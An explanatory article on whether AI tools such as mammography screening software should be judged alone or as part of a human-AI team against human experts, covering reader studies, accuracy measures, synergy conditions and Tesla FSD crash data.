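# AI Alone or Human with AI: Which Performance Should Be Compared with Human Experts?

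## What it means to accept an AI because it matches human experts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work in which a mistake can injure or kill someone, such as looking for cancer in X-ray images. Before such a system goes into use, someone has to make an acceptance decision. A regulator permits its sale, a hospital buys it and switches it on, or an operator such as an airline or a national screening programme builds it into its routine. People who favour acceptance often argue that the system performs at least as well as human experts. That claim can refer to the AI working alone or to a person working with the AI, and the two readings can lead to opposite decisions about the same software.

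Radiology, the specialty that interprets medical images, has used computer aids for about 30 years and supplies most of the evidence. Two decisions from September 2026 illustrate the range of roles these tools can have. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth that marks suspected abnormalities for a clinician to look at (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). In Europe, the Berlin company Vara obtained certification for software that can report a clearly normal mammogram (a breast X-ray) without any radiologist seeing it. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes this as the first clearance of its kind in breast screening.

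A regulator's permission is seldom the final decision on whether an AI tool is used. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, advises each hospital to check whether the accuracy in the regulator's files holds for its own patients and scanners. It cites a commercial breast-screening model whose recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, shifted so much after a software update that its users had to reset the threshold. Adoption can also depend on national guidelines. Vara itself does not expect any screening programme to adopt the new mode immediately.

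### The human-parity argument

The argument is roughly that patients and health services already tolerate the error rate of qualified experts, so giving the task to an AI that makes no more errors than they do on a fair test leaves patients no worse off, and may save time or relieve scarce staff.

This argument has force because it does not hold a machine to a standard of perfection that no doctor meets, and it sets a bar that can be measured. There is also practical pressure in breast screening, where radiologists are in short supply but European programmes usually have two of them read every mammogram, even though around 97% are normal by Vara's estimate. The premise about errors also has support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, reports that AI alone matched the average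 radiologist in early experiments.

But the conclusion also requires that the test resemble the clinic and that the errors have comparable consequences. Vara concedes that even the best model's performance can shift with new hardware, new sites or a changing population. Brady and colleagues would have a hospital ask how often an error occurs, how likely someone is to notice it, whether anyone can still correct it, and how it affects the patient if left uncorrected. Two readers with the same number of misses can differ a good deal on the last three.

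In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points to a seldom examined assumption that a model's accuracy passes to the clinician who uses it. If a hospital plans to have doctors make decisions with the AI's output in view, a test of the AI alone does not measure how well the doctors and the AI will perform together.

### One mammogram tool, five ways of using it

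A single product can do very different jobs, as Vara's software does. In the PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites where radiologists could use the software. In the German programme, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman.

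In the most familiar arrangement, *advice beside the image*, the radiologist reads with the AI's marks on the screen, sometimes with a score for how suspicious each finding looks. The radiologist may therefore see the AI's assessment before forming their own. Products that only mark a region date from the early 2000s, and according to Vara, they flagged too many harmless findings.

A *prompt after the first read* reverses that order. In PRAIM, the radiologist first read the examination without help. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert, which Vara calls a safety net, and outlined the suspicious region. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the alert.

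The software acts as a *triage filter* when it sorts examinations before anyone reads them. It tagged 57% of the PRAIM examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. Radiologists using the tool still opened those examinations, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for those it left unclassified.

The AI can also replace the second reader. In a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while the usual two radiologists found 250, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. A more cautious version counts the AI as second reader only when it agrees with the first radiologist, and sends disagreements to another human. Ng and colleagues simulated this on more than 280,000 mammography examinations, and it could avoid up to 87% of second human readings, according to the review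 *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

Finally, the AI can be the *sole decision-maker*. Vara's new certificate allows its software to close the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads every other one. A monitoring system returns a site to full human reading if performance signals move outside set limits. In eye medicine, an AI was already screening people with diabetes for retinal damage without a specialist checking the result.

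Evidence for one of these uses does not automatically apply to another. Constantin points out that Vara's headline study, PRAIM, tested a different mode from the one on the certificate. Radiologists in PRAIM still read the examinations tagged normal, which the certificate does not require. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every "normal" tag had been final. Compared with the group without AI, cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher, rather than the 17.6% observed, and recalls would have been 15% lower. That is encouraging, but it is a recalculation from an observational study in which radiologists chose whether to use the tool for each examination. Vara also funded the study, as MedTech Dive notes. A trial in which the software closed cases on its own would be stronger evidence.

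### Sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve

Judging whether an AI matches an expert requires a measure of how well each performs. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure for rare diseases. If 60 of 10,000 screened women have breast cancer, a reader who calls every mammogram normal is right 99.4% of the time but misses all 60 cancers.

Researchers therefore report two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose a radiologist has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%. Among the 10,000 women the results would be:

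| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| No cancer | 199 | 9,741 | 9,940 |

The radiologist flags 244 women, of whom 45 have cancer, and misses 15 other cancers. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged women who have cancer, is about 18%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is.

An AI with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would find 48 cancers, three more than the radiologist, but raise 398 false alarms, 199 more than the radiologist. To say whether it has matched the expert, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary recalls finding one more cancer is worth.

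Most AI systems give each case a score and flag it as suspicious if the score is above a threshold. The choice of threshold determines the balance between the two kinds of error. For example, suppose the images of two women with cancer score 90 and 40, and those of three healthy women score 60, 30 and 10. A threshold of 70 catches one of the two cancers and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 35 catches both cancers but also flags one healthy woman. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold.

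The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has six pairs of one cancer image and one healthy image. The cancer image that scored 90 ranks above all three healthy images, and the one that scored 40 ranks above two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

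An AUC lets researchers compare systems whose makers chose different thresholds. But Ciurescu and colleagues urge readers to give more weight to sensitivity and specificity, because the AUC averages over thresholds that no screening programme would use. Two systems with the same AUC can perform quite differently at the threshold a programme uses. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 studies of AI working alone on mammograms and found an average AUC of 0.890. They estimated that the AUC in a new setting would probably fall between 0.731 and 0.960, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent tests. They conclude that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and triage tool, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist.

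The pooled figures for the other two measures, from nine studies, were a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. Sánchez reports that ordinary double reading in a large Swedish trial reached 73.8% and 98.5%. The comparison is loose because the women and procedures were different, but it shows that two methods can have similar sensitivity even when one has a false-alarm rate about five times as high.

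All of these measures depend on knowing who really has the disease, which is determined by a procedure called the *reference standard*. The studies that Ciurescu and colleagues pooled had to confirm cancers by examining tissue and negative results by at least 12 months of follow-up without cancer. In other studies, a panel of clinicians decides. Eisemann and colleagues describe a problem with using old screening records. If only the AI finds an image suspicious, the woman never had the further tests that could have shown whether the AI was right.

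### How a reader study works

The usual way to test whether an AI helps clinicians is a *reader study*, in which several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without it. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for makers of detection aids, describes the design in detail. The normal comparator is the clinician reading without the device. For a device intended as a second reader, double reading by two clinicians is another option.

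In a *crossover* design, the researchers split the cases at random into two groups. In the first session, each clinician reads group A without the AI and group B with it. In the second session, the groups swap. Every clinician therefore reads every case both ways, and any effect of the session, such as practice, cancels out. A *washout period* separates the sessions so that clinicians forget the images. The FDA recommends at least four weeks.

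A sequential design is quicker. The clinician reads a case unaided, records an answer, then sees the AI's output and may revise. This suits devices that prompt clinicians after their first read, because the study matches how the device will be used. But the second look gives the clinician extra time, which might improve the answer even without AI, and a clinician who knows that help is coming may be less careful the first time. The FDA suggests randomly withholding the AI on some cases and telling the clinician whether it is available only after they record their unaided answer.

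Reader studies also contain far more disease than ordinary practice. At a rate of 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a study would need about 33,000 mammograms to include 200 cancers, and every clinician would have to read them all twice. Researchers instead enrich the test set with diseased cases. In one chest X-ray study described in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, 30 radiologists and residents read 120 images, 60 of which contained malignant nodules.

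Enrichment makes the study feasible but distorts some of its results. In a test set of 500 cancers and 500 healthy cases, the radiologist from the earlier example would correctly flag 375 cancers and raise 10 false alarms. The positive predictive value would rise from 18% to 97%, although the radiologist is no better. Sensitivity and specificity can change too, because clinicians who realise that disease is common in the set may look for it differently. They also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answer. A field trial avoids most of these problems but has to enrol a great many patients.

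### Why the unit of comparison matters

The *unit of comparison* is what is compared with human experts, either the AI alone or the human and AI together. PRAIM shows how much the performance of the two can differ. Among the 260,739 women in its AI group, the safety-net alert appeared on 2,233 examinations. Radiologists rejected it more than half the time, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Another 8,032 examinations went to the consensus conference although the software had tagged them as normal, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. In a test of the software alone, those 20 cancers would count as misses, and every alert would count as a flag whether or not a radiologist acted on it.

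The pair's performance also depends on how and when the AI's output is shown. The FDA lists the timing of the output and the number, size and outline of the marks as factors. Brady and colleagues cite a study of lung nodules in which many radiologists preferred marks drawn on the image, but only a plain text output improved their performance. Changing the display can therefore change the assisted result without changing the AI's own accuracy.

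*Automation bias* is the human tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than it deserves, and so to adopt its errors. The idea comes from research on how flight crews work with cockpit equipment. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots who overlooked a problem because no automated aid had flagged it, or who followed a wrong automated message although other instruments contradicted it. A radiologist can make the same two mistakes, by passing over a tumour that the software left unmarked or by recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark. Brady and colleagues warn that fatigue and short staffing, the conditions under which hospitals most want help from AI, may make automation bias worse.

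## Three different comparisons: AI alone, human with AI, and unaided human

Suppose a hospital has measured accuracy on the same cases in three ways: for clinicians without the AI (H), for the AI when its output counts as the final answer (A), and for clinicians who can see the AI's output when they decide (T, for *team*). The team includes the human, the AI and the procedure that joins them. These three numbers allow three comparisons, each relevant to a different decision.

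### What each comparison can justify

Comparing the *AI alone with the unaided human* (A against H) shows whether the AI would do at least as well if it made the decision in the human's place. Claims of human parity usually take this form. If the AI passes, the result can support letting it decide alone on cases like those in the test. The result gives little support to using the AI as an adviser, because nobody in the test had to act on its advice.

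Comparing the *team with the unaided human* (T against H) shows whether people do better with the AI than without it. If they do, that can support giving the tool to the people who already do the work and will keep making the decisions, but not removing them, because the team's result includes their contribution.

Comparing the *team with the AI alone* (T against A) shows whether human involvement improves on the AI's answers. If the team is more accurate, that is a reason to keep a person in the decision. If it isn't, the hospital may still want a person there, but it needs another reason, such as legal responsibility.

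Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, name two of the possible outcomes. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the unaided human (T > H). *Synergy* means that the team does better than both the unaided human and the AI alone (T > H and T > A). A team that beats only the AI achieves neither. For example, if clinicians get 900 cases right unaided, the AI alone gets 700 and the two together get 850, the team has beaten the AI, but the clinicians would have done better without it.

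Other researchers use these terms differently. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses "complementarity" for what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, and defines it as the team having a lower average error than either the human or the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, an experiment in which 667 people solved reasoning problems, uses "synergy" for an improvement over humans working alone, which is only augmentation. Readers who see "synergy" in a headline therefore need to check whether the team also beat the AI.

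### The same 1,000 cases under each comparison

Suppose that, of the same 1,000 cases, the unaided human gets 800 right, the AI alone gets 900, and the human with AI gets 885. For simplicity, this example treats all errors as equally serious and ignores sampling error.

| Comparison | Correct answers | Difference | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI alone against unaided human | 900 vs 800 | +100 | Passed |
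| Team against unaided human | 885 vs 800 | +85 | Passed |
| Team against AI alone | 885 vs 900 | −15 | Failed |

The example shows augmentation but no synergy. A hospital that now relies on unaided clinicians makes 200 errors. It would make 115 if it gave them the AI as an adviser, and 100 if it let the AI decide. A company selling an assistant and a company selling a replacement could each cite a true result from this table. But we can't infer that clinicians who use a 90%-accurate AI will be at least 90% accurate themselves. In the example, they overrule correct AI answers in 15 more cases than they fix wrong ones.

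Real experiments have produced the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. Seeing the predictions raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but it was still four points below the AI's.

The same researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of birds, using the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. This time people were more accurate than the AI, at 81% against 73%. When people could see the AI's predictions, they reached 90%, so this human-AI team did show synergy. A buyer who considered only how the AI performed alone would have rejected the bird classifier as worse than a person, although using it cut people's error rate from 19% to 10%.

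Ferrario and colleagues point out that synergy is a relative measure, so a poor team can achieve it if its members are even worse on their own. They also warn that a gain over the whole set can hide a loss in one group of patients. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cases come from patients with an unusual anatomy. Unaided clinicians get 80 of those cases and 720 of the other 900 right, while the team gets 60 and 825 right. The totals are still 800 and 885, so the overall comparison still shows augmentation, but the patients with unusual anatomy would be better off with unaided clinicians.

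### Which human performance to use as the yardstick

The result also depends on whose unaided score is the baseline, even when the AI and the clinicians using it stay the same. Suppose the 800 in the example is an average reader's score, a specialist in the disease gets 910 of the same cases right, and two ordinary readers, with a third to arbitrate when they disagree, get 890. The AI, at 900, beats the average reader and narrowly beats the pair, but loses to the specialist. The human-AI team, at 885, beats only the average reader.

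Mammography researchers face this choice. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists each read 150 mammograms. They took the radiologist who ranked sixth to represent a typical reader. An AI that beats this reader may not beat the five who ranked higher. Their second analysis used Swedish screening records, which held two radiologists' separate decisions and their joint decision. They used only one radiologist's decisions, to imitate the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan. That comparison suits an American hospital, but a Swedish programme considering the same AI would learn more from a comparison with the joint decision, because that is what its patients get now.

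The natural baseline is what would happen to the same cases without the AI. That may be a specialist's opinion in a teaching hospital, or a junior doctor's opinion or a wait until morning in a small hospital at night.

In an airliner, the unaided baseline is a crew of two pilots, who check each other's work and already rely on an autopilot and automatic warnings. One pilot with more automation has to do at least as well as that crew, and a lone pilot flying by hand would be far too weak a comparison. "Unaided" therefore means without the new system, though usually still with other machines.

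*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a stricter bar for synergy, which takes the better of the human and the AI on each case rather than overall. If at least one of the clinician and the AI was right in 960 of the 1,000 cases, the bar rises from 900 to 960. Ferrario proves that a team cannot exceed this bar if each of its answers is either the human's or the AI's. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the bar works better as an upper limit, showing how much a team could gain by always choosing correctly between the two, than as a standard the team must meet.

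### A filter that decides some cases unseen

Some software is hard to assign to one of the three comparisons because it handles some cases alone and leaves the others to a human. A *rule-out* filter, for example, removes the scans it classes as negative from the reading queue, so no radiologist sees them. Ordinary AI triage does not raise this problem. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) describes it as software that moves scans with urgent findings up the queue.

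The comparison should then cover the whole workflow, including the scans that nobody read. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) does this by comparing radiologists who have the filter with radiologists who read every scan. Counting only the scans that still reach a radiologist would overstate the workflow's sensitivity. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 women have cancer. The filter removes 500 scans, including four that show cancer, and the radiologist finds 80 of the remaining 96 cancers. The radiologist's sensitivity is 83% on the scans they read, but the workflow's is 80%.

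Even when the workflow performs well, the relevant comparison for the removed scans is between the AI alone and the unaided human, because the AI's decision on those scans is final. That comparison requires knowing how many of those four cancers a radiologist would have found.

Mastrianni and colleagues calculated how such filters would have changed past readings. A filter can only turn a radiologist's recall into an all-clear. It cannot find a cancer the radiologist would have missed, so its direct benefit is fewer false alarms. In the Swedish records, where the AI outperformed the radiologist (AUC 0.91 against 0.85), a filter set to remove about half of the healthy women's scans would have raised specificity by four to seven percentage points, depending on breast density. Sensitivity would have fallen by at most 0.2 points.

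The researchers also tested an AI that was weaker than the radiologists, on images from Emory University in Atlanta (AUC 0.789 against 0.847). Removing half of the healthy images raised specificity from 76.8% to 88.2% but lowered sensitivity from 76.3% to 69.7%. Because fewer false alarms came with more missed cancers, the researchers modelled the full ROC curves and compared sensitivity at equal false-alarm rates. Even with this weaker AI, the workflow found more cancers than the radiologist alone when the filter was set to remove 70% of healthy images and the false-alarm rate was below about 15%.

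Whether there is synergy can depend on the filter's threshold. When the Swedish filter removed 80% of healthy women's scans, the workflow beat both the radiologist and the AI alone over a range of false-alarm rates. When it removed only 20% or 40%, the workflow still beat the radiologist but generally did worse than the AI alone. In the Dutch study, where the AI was far ahead of the sixth-ranked radiologist, no arrangement the researchers modelled beat the AI alone. All these figures are based on the assumption that radiologists would judge the remaining scans exactly as before. Mastrianni and colleagues consider that unlikely, because a filter makes disease more common among the scans radiologists read, and radiologists shift their thresholds when that happens.

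### A record earned under supervision

A human supervises driver-assistance systems at all times, so their records never show how the machine performs alone. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes on the way to a chosen destination while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The Dutch vehicle authority (RDW), which approved the system, stresses in its *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands* that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

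Tesla reports about 5.1 million miles per major collision off the highway with FSD on, compared with about 0.7 million for an estimated US average. That makes driving with FSD look seven times safer. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) note in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that the average includes many old cars without modern safety features. They put the advantage at 1.7 times when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have those features. Tesla describes the comparison within its own fleet as the most direct.

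Even the smaller figure may be too high. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that drivers probably use FSD more on easy roads. He also objects that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active within five seconds before it, whereas US federal reporting rules use a 30-second window. If a driver takes over late and crashes six seconds afterwards, Tesla would not count the crash against FSD, although the system may have created the danger.

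Even if the 1.7 is right, it compares a team with an unaided human, because, as Nebot and Berrio Perez explain, safety under supervision depends on both the software and the driver's ability to monitor it and step in. Deciding whether to remove the driver would require comparing the AI alone with the unaided human, and the crash record does not show how the AI performs alone. Suppose that over 10 million miles the software makes 50 mistakes that would each cause a major collision if no one intervened, and drivers catch 48 of them. The record shows two collisions, or one per 5 million miles. Without the drivers there would have been 50, or one per 200,000 miles. Much better software with less attentive drivers could produce the same record. PRAIM has a similar limitation as evidence for Vara's certificate.

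Evidence for removing the driver has to come mainly from cars driving without one. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla hopes to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only where its Robotaxi taxi service operates. The Robotaxi fleet had driven 1 million unsupervised miles by early September 2026, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). The Next Web puts the crash rate of the fleet in Austin, Texas, at about four times the human average. A million miles is too few to show whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. Tesla estimates that the US average is one major collision per 0.7 million miles, and a fleet no safer than that would have about a one-in-four chance of driving a million miles without a major collision.

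## When a person and an AI together can beat both, and when they cannot

In the example of 1,000 cases, the AI alone got 900 right, but the clinicians who could see its answers got 885 right. Their score depends on how often they accepted the AI's right answers and how often they caught its wrong ones, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show either rate.

### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

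Suppose a person reviews every answer from the AI and makes the final decision. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the chance that the reviewer keeps a right answer, and *c* the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one. The team's accuracy is

T = a·r + (1 − a)·c

With a = 0.90, r = 0.95 and c = 0.30, the reviewer keeps 855 of the 900 right answers and corrects 30 of the 100 wrong ones, so T = 0.885. The team beats the AI only if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

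(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − r)

Here the reviewer spoils 45 right answers, so they would have to correct more than 45 of the 100 errors (c above 0.45).

When the AI is more accurate, a reviewer must correct a larger share of its errors to improve on it, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. At a = 0.99, only 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A reviewer who keeps 99% of the right answers still spoils about 9.9 of them, and so must correct more than 99% of the errors (c > 0.99). A reviewer who keeps 95% spoils about 50, and could not make up for that even by correcting all 10 errors.

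The formula holds for any reviewer, as long as every answer is right or wrong and all errors count equally. But it can't predict how a new AI will change the result, because *r* and *c* may change too. For example, a reviewer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compiles the counts needed to calculate both rates in seven clinical experiments. Clinicians first made a diagnosis unaided, then saw an AI's answer, then made a final decision. Two of the experiments make a useful contrast. In one, radiologists classified knee injuries on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists had help from a real AI in diagnosing growths in video clips of the bowel.

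| | Knee MRI | Bowel endoscopy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinicians unaided | 76% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Right AI answers kept (r) | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong AI answers corrected (c) | 66% | 42% |
| c needed to beat the AI | 81% | 15% |
| Clinicians with AI | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, but they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers, and together with the AI they did worse than the AI alone. The endoscopists and the AI together did better than either did alone.

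Campagner and colleagues also prove a general condition for synergy. If the team always keeps an answer on which the human and the AI agree, it beats both of them exactly when two conditions hold. In the cases where the team chooses the human's answer over the AI's, the AI must be wrong more often than right. In the cases where it chooses the AI's answer over the human's, the human must be wrong more often than right. If the AI is more accurate than the human, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the human. If the team sometimes rejects a shared answer, the condition for beating the AI is the keep-and-correct inequality above.

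Synergy appeared in three of the seven experiments. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, who made far more errors by dismissing its good advice than by following its bad advice. In the knee study, for example, radiologists kept a wrong first answer when the AI was right in 238 readings, but gave up a right first answer for a wrong AI answer in only 21. Campagner and colleagues call this lack of synergy a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, but the dismissal of good advice fits their counts better.

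### When the human and the AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer can correct an AI error only if they can tell that something is wrong, which is harder when they would have made the same mistake. Ferrario's stricter bar for synergy is the score of a perfect chooser, who is wrong only when both the human and the AI are wrong. If the human alone makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases and the AI alone makes 100, a perfect chooser would make between 0 and 100 errors, depending on how many cases both get wrong.

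If the errors are independent, the human is also wrong on 20% of the AI's 100 errors. Both are wrong in those 20 cases, so the perfect chooser gets 980 right. If every AI error is also a human error, both are wrong in 100 cases. The perfect chooser then gets 900 right, the same as the AI alone, so no way of choosing between the two answers can produce synergy.

In practice, teams are far from perfect at choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. If their errors are independent and the question is yes-or-no, the person and the AI disagree in 260 cases, and the AI is right in 180 of them. The team must therefore settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly to do better than always following the AI. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would give 850 right answers in total, compared with the AI's 900.

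A team can perform poorly even when the person and the AI rarely make the same errors. In the knee study, the radiologist and the AI were both wrong on about 5% of readings, close to what independent errors would produce. In the bowel study, both were wrong on 13%, about twice the rate expected from independent errors. The knee team had more room for improvement but used less of it. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have given scores of 95% in the knee study and 87% in the bowel study, but the actual teams scored 77% and 80%.

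A team that doesn't have to pick one of the two answers can score higher than the perfect chooser. Ferrario and colleagues point out that when there are several possible diagnoses, a team can settle on one that neither member proposed. A team can also average numerical estimates. If a doctor estimates a tumour at 8 mm, the AI estimates 14 mm and the true size is 11 mm, averaging the two estimates gives the correct size.

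Ferrario proves a stricter limit for yes-or-no questions. If the human and the AI each give a probability of disease, and the team's probability always lies between the two, the team cannot beat the perfect chooser under any scoring rule in which putting more probability on the truth never worsens the score. This limit does not apply when the team's probability can be higher or lower than both. For example, if disease and health are equally likely beforehand, and the human and the AI each have independent evidence that puts the chance of disease at 80%, the combined chance is about 94%.

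A second look at the patient can also help when the person and the AI were both wrong at first. In an experiment on spinal fractures that Campagner and colleagues include, the orthopaedists and the AI both started out wrong in only 14 readings, and the orthopaedists ended up right in 10 of them.

### The best possible combination of two signals

Choosing between two final answers wastes information, because a doctor who is nearly certain may give the same answer as one who is guessing. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows how much a team could gain by combining the evidence behind the answers instead.

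In the theory, each case gives the observer a signal of how suspicious it looks. Diseased cases give stronger signals than healthy ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The observer's *sensitivity index*, written d, is the distance between the two groups' average signals, measured in standard deviations. (It differs from the sensitivity of a medical test.) An accuracy of 80% corresponds to d = 1.68 and an accuracy of 90% to d = 2.56 if half the cases are diseased, the two groups' signals follow bell curves of equal width, and the observer sets the threshold for calling a case diseased midway between the two averages.

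Let the human's index be h and the machine's m. If the random parts of their signals are independent, the best possible combination has

d = √(h² + m²)

With h = 1.68 and m = 2.56, this gives d = 3.07, or an accuracy of 93.7%. So an 80%-accurate human could in principle raise the accuracy of a 90%-accurate AI by almost four percentage points by contributing some evidence that the AI lacks, even without being better than the AI at any particular kind of case.

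Usually, though, a blurred image misleads both of them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derive a formula that allows for a correlation ρ between the two signals. In the notation used here, it is

d² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.5, the same human and AI together reach only 90.4%, so almost all of the gain is gone. The gain disappears completely when ρ equals the ratio of the weaker index to the stronger, here about 0.66. Above that point the formula gives a gain again, because the ideal combination *subtracts* part of the weaker signal, using it mainly to measure the noise that both signals share. A computer with enough data could do this, but a doctor glancing at a score is unlikely to.

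The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that whoever combines the signals sees both in full and knows how reliable and how correlated they are. A clinician who sees only an outline on an image knows much less.

Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by having a computer combine the judgments. People classified images with added noise and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model merged their answers and ratings with the scores from image-recognition software. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, and around 0.7 between two people or two machines. In the two-answer model above, two equally good partners who are each 80% accurate would reach 84.3% at a correlation of 0.4, but only 81.9% at 0.7. This favours pairing a person with a machine over pairing two people, provided the machine is good enough. When the researchers used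 AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier, the mixed pair did not always beat two people.

People can also combine evidence by telling each other how confident they are. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, a study of pairs of people, uses a model in which partners with sensitivities h and m have a joint sensitivity of (h + m)/√2. If the partners are 80% and 90% accurate, the pair gets 93.3%, almost the ideal result. But if the weaker partner is only 65% accurate, the pair gets about 88%, less than the stronger partner's 90%. This happens because each partner reports confidence relative to their own noise, which gives the weaker partner's confidence too much weight. Sharing confidence helps only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than about 41% of the stronger partner's.

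*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better partner once the correlation between the two partners' errors passes a certain threshold. This can't be true in general, because for two equally good partners the formula above reduces to d² = 2h²/(1 + ρ), which is larger than h² at every correlation below 1. The paper's approximate threshold also fails when accuracy is far from chance. For two partners who are each 80% accurate, the threshold is 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1.

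The data support the more modest conclusion that high correlation makes the possible gain small, perhaps too small to be worth a doctor's time. Among 4,000 human-AI pairs, those below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and those above it gained 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no rule for combining a doctor's and an AI's probabilities, such as averaging them or following whichever of the two is surer, is safe in every setting.

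Peng and colleagues assume that both partners are *calibrated*, meaning that their probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, exactly 20% of the patients to whom the doctor gives a 20% chance of disease have it. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the weaker partner, whatever the mix of cases. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same partner, except possibly when the other is completely certain. Any rule that lets both partners influence the answer when neither is certain will therefore, in some setting, be less accurate than either partner alone.

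The construction in their proof yields this example with 100 patients (83% stands for five-sixths):

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Average |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | healthy | 20% | 83% | 52% |
| 2 | diseased | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| 40 | diseased | 100% | 83% | 92% |
| 8 | healthy | 83% | 20% | 52% |
| 2 | diseased | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 40 | diseased | 83% | 100% | 92% |

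Both partners are calibrated. The doctor gives a 20% chance of disease to 10 patients, of whom 2 are diseased, 83% to 48 patients, of whom 40 are diseased, and 100% to the other 42, who are all diseased. The AI gives the same probabilities to the same numbers of patients, but the 10 patients it puts at 20% are different ones. Each partner alone, diagnosing disease above 50%, gets 90 of the 100 patients right. But the average of their two probabilities is above 50% for every patient, so using the average means diagnosing disease in all 100 and getting only 84 right. Following the more confident partner also gets 84 right.

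The proof constructs such cases for any rule that doesn't always follow the same partner. In the first 50 patients, the rule and the AI each get 42 right, while the doctor gets 48. In the other 50, the rule gets as many right as the doctor but fewer than the AI. Over all 100 patients, the rule therefore gets fewer right than either the doctor or the AI.

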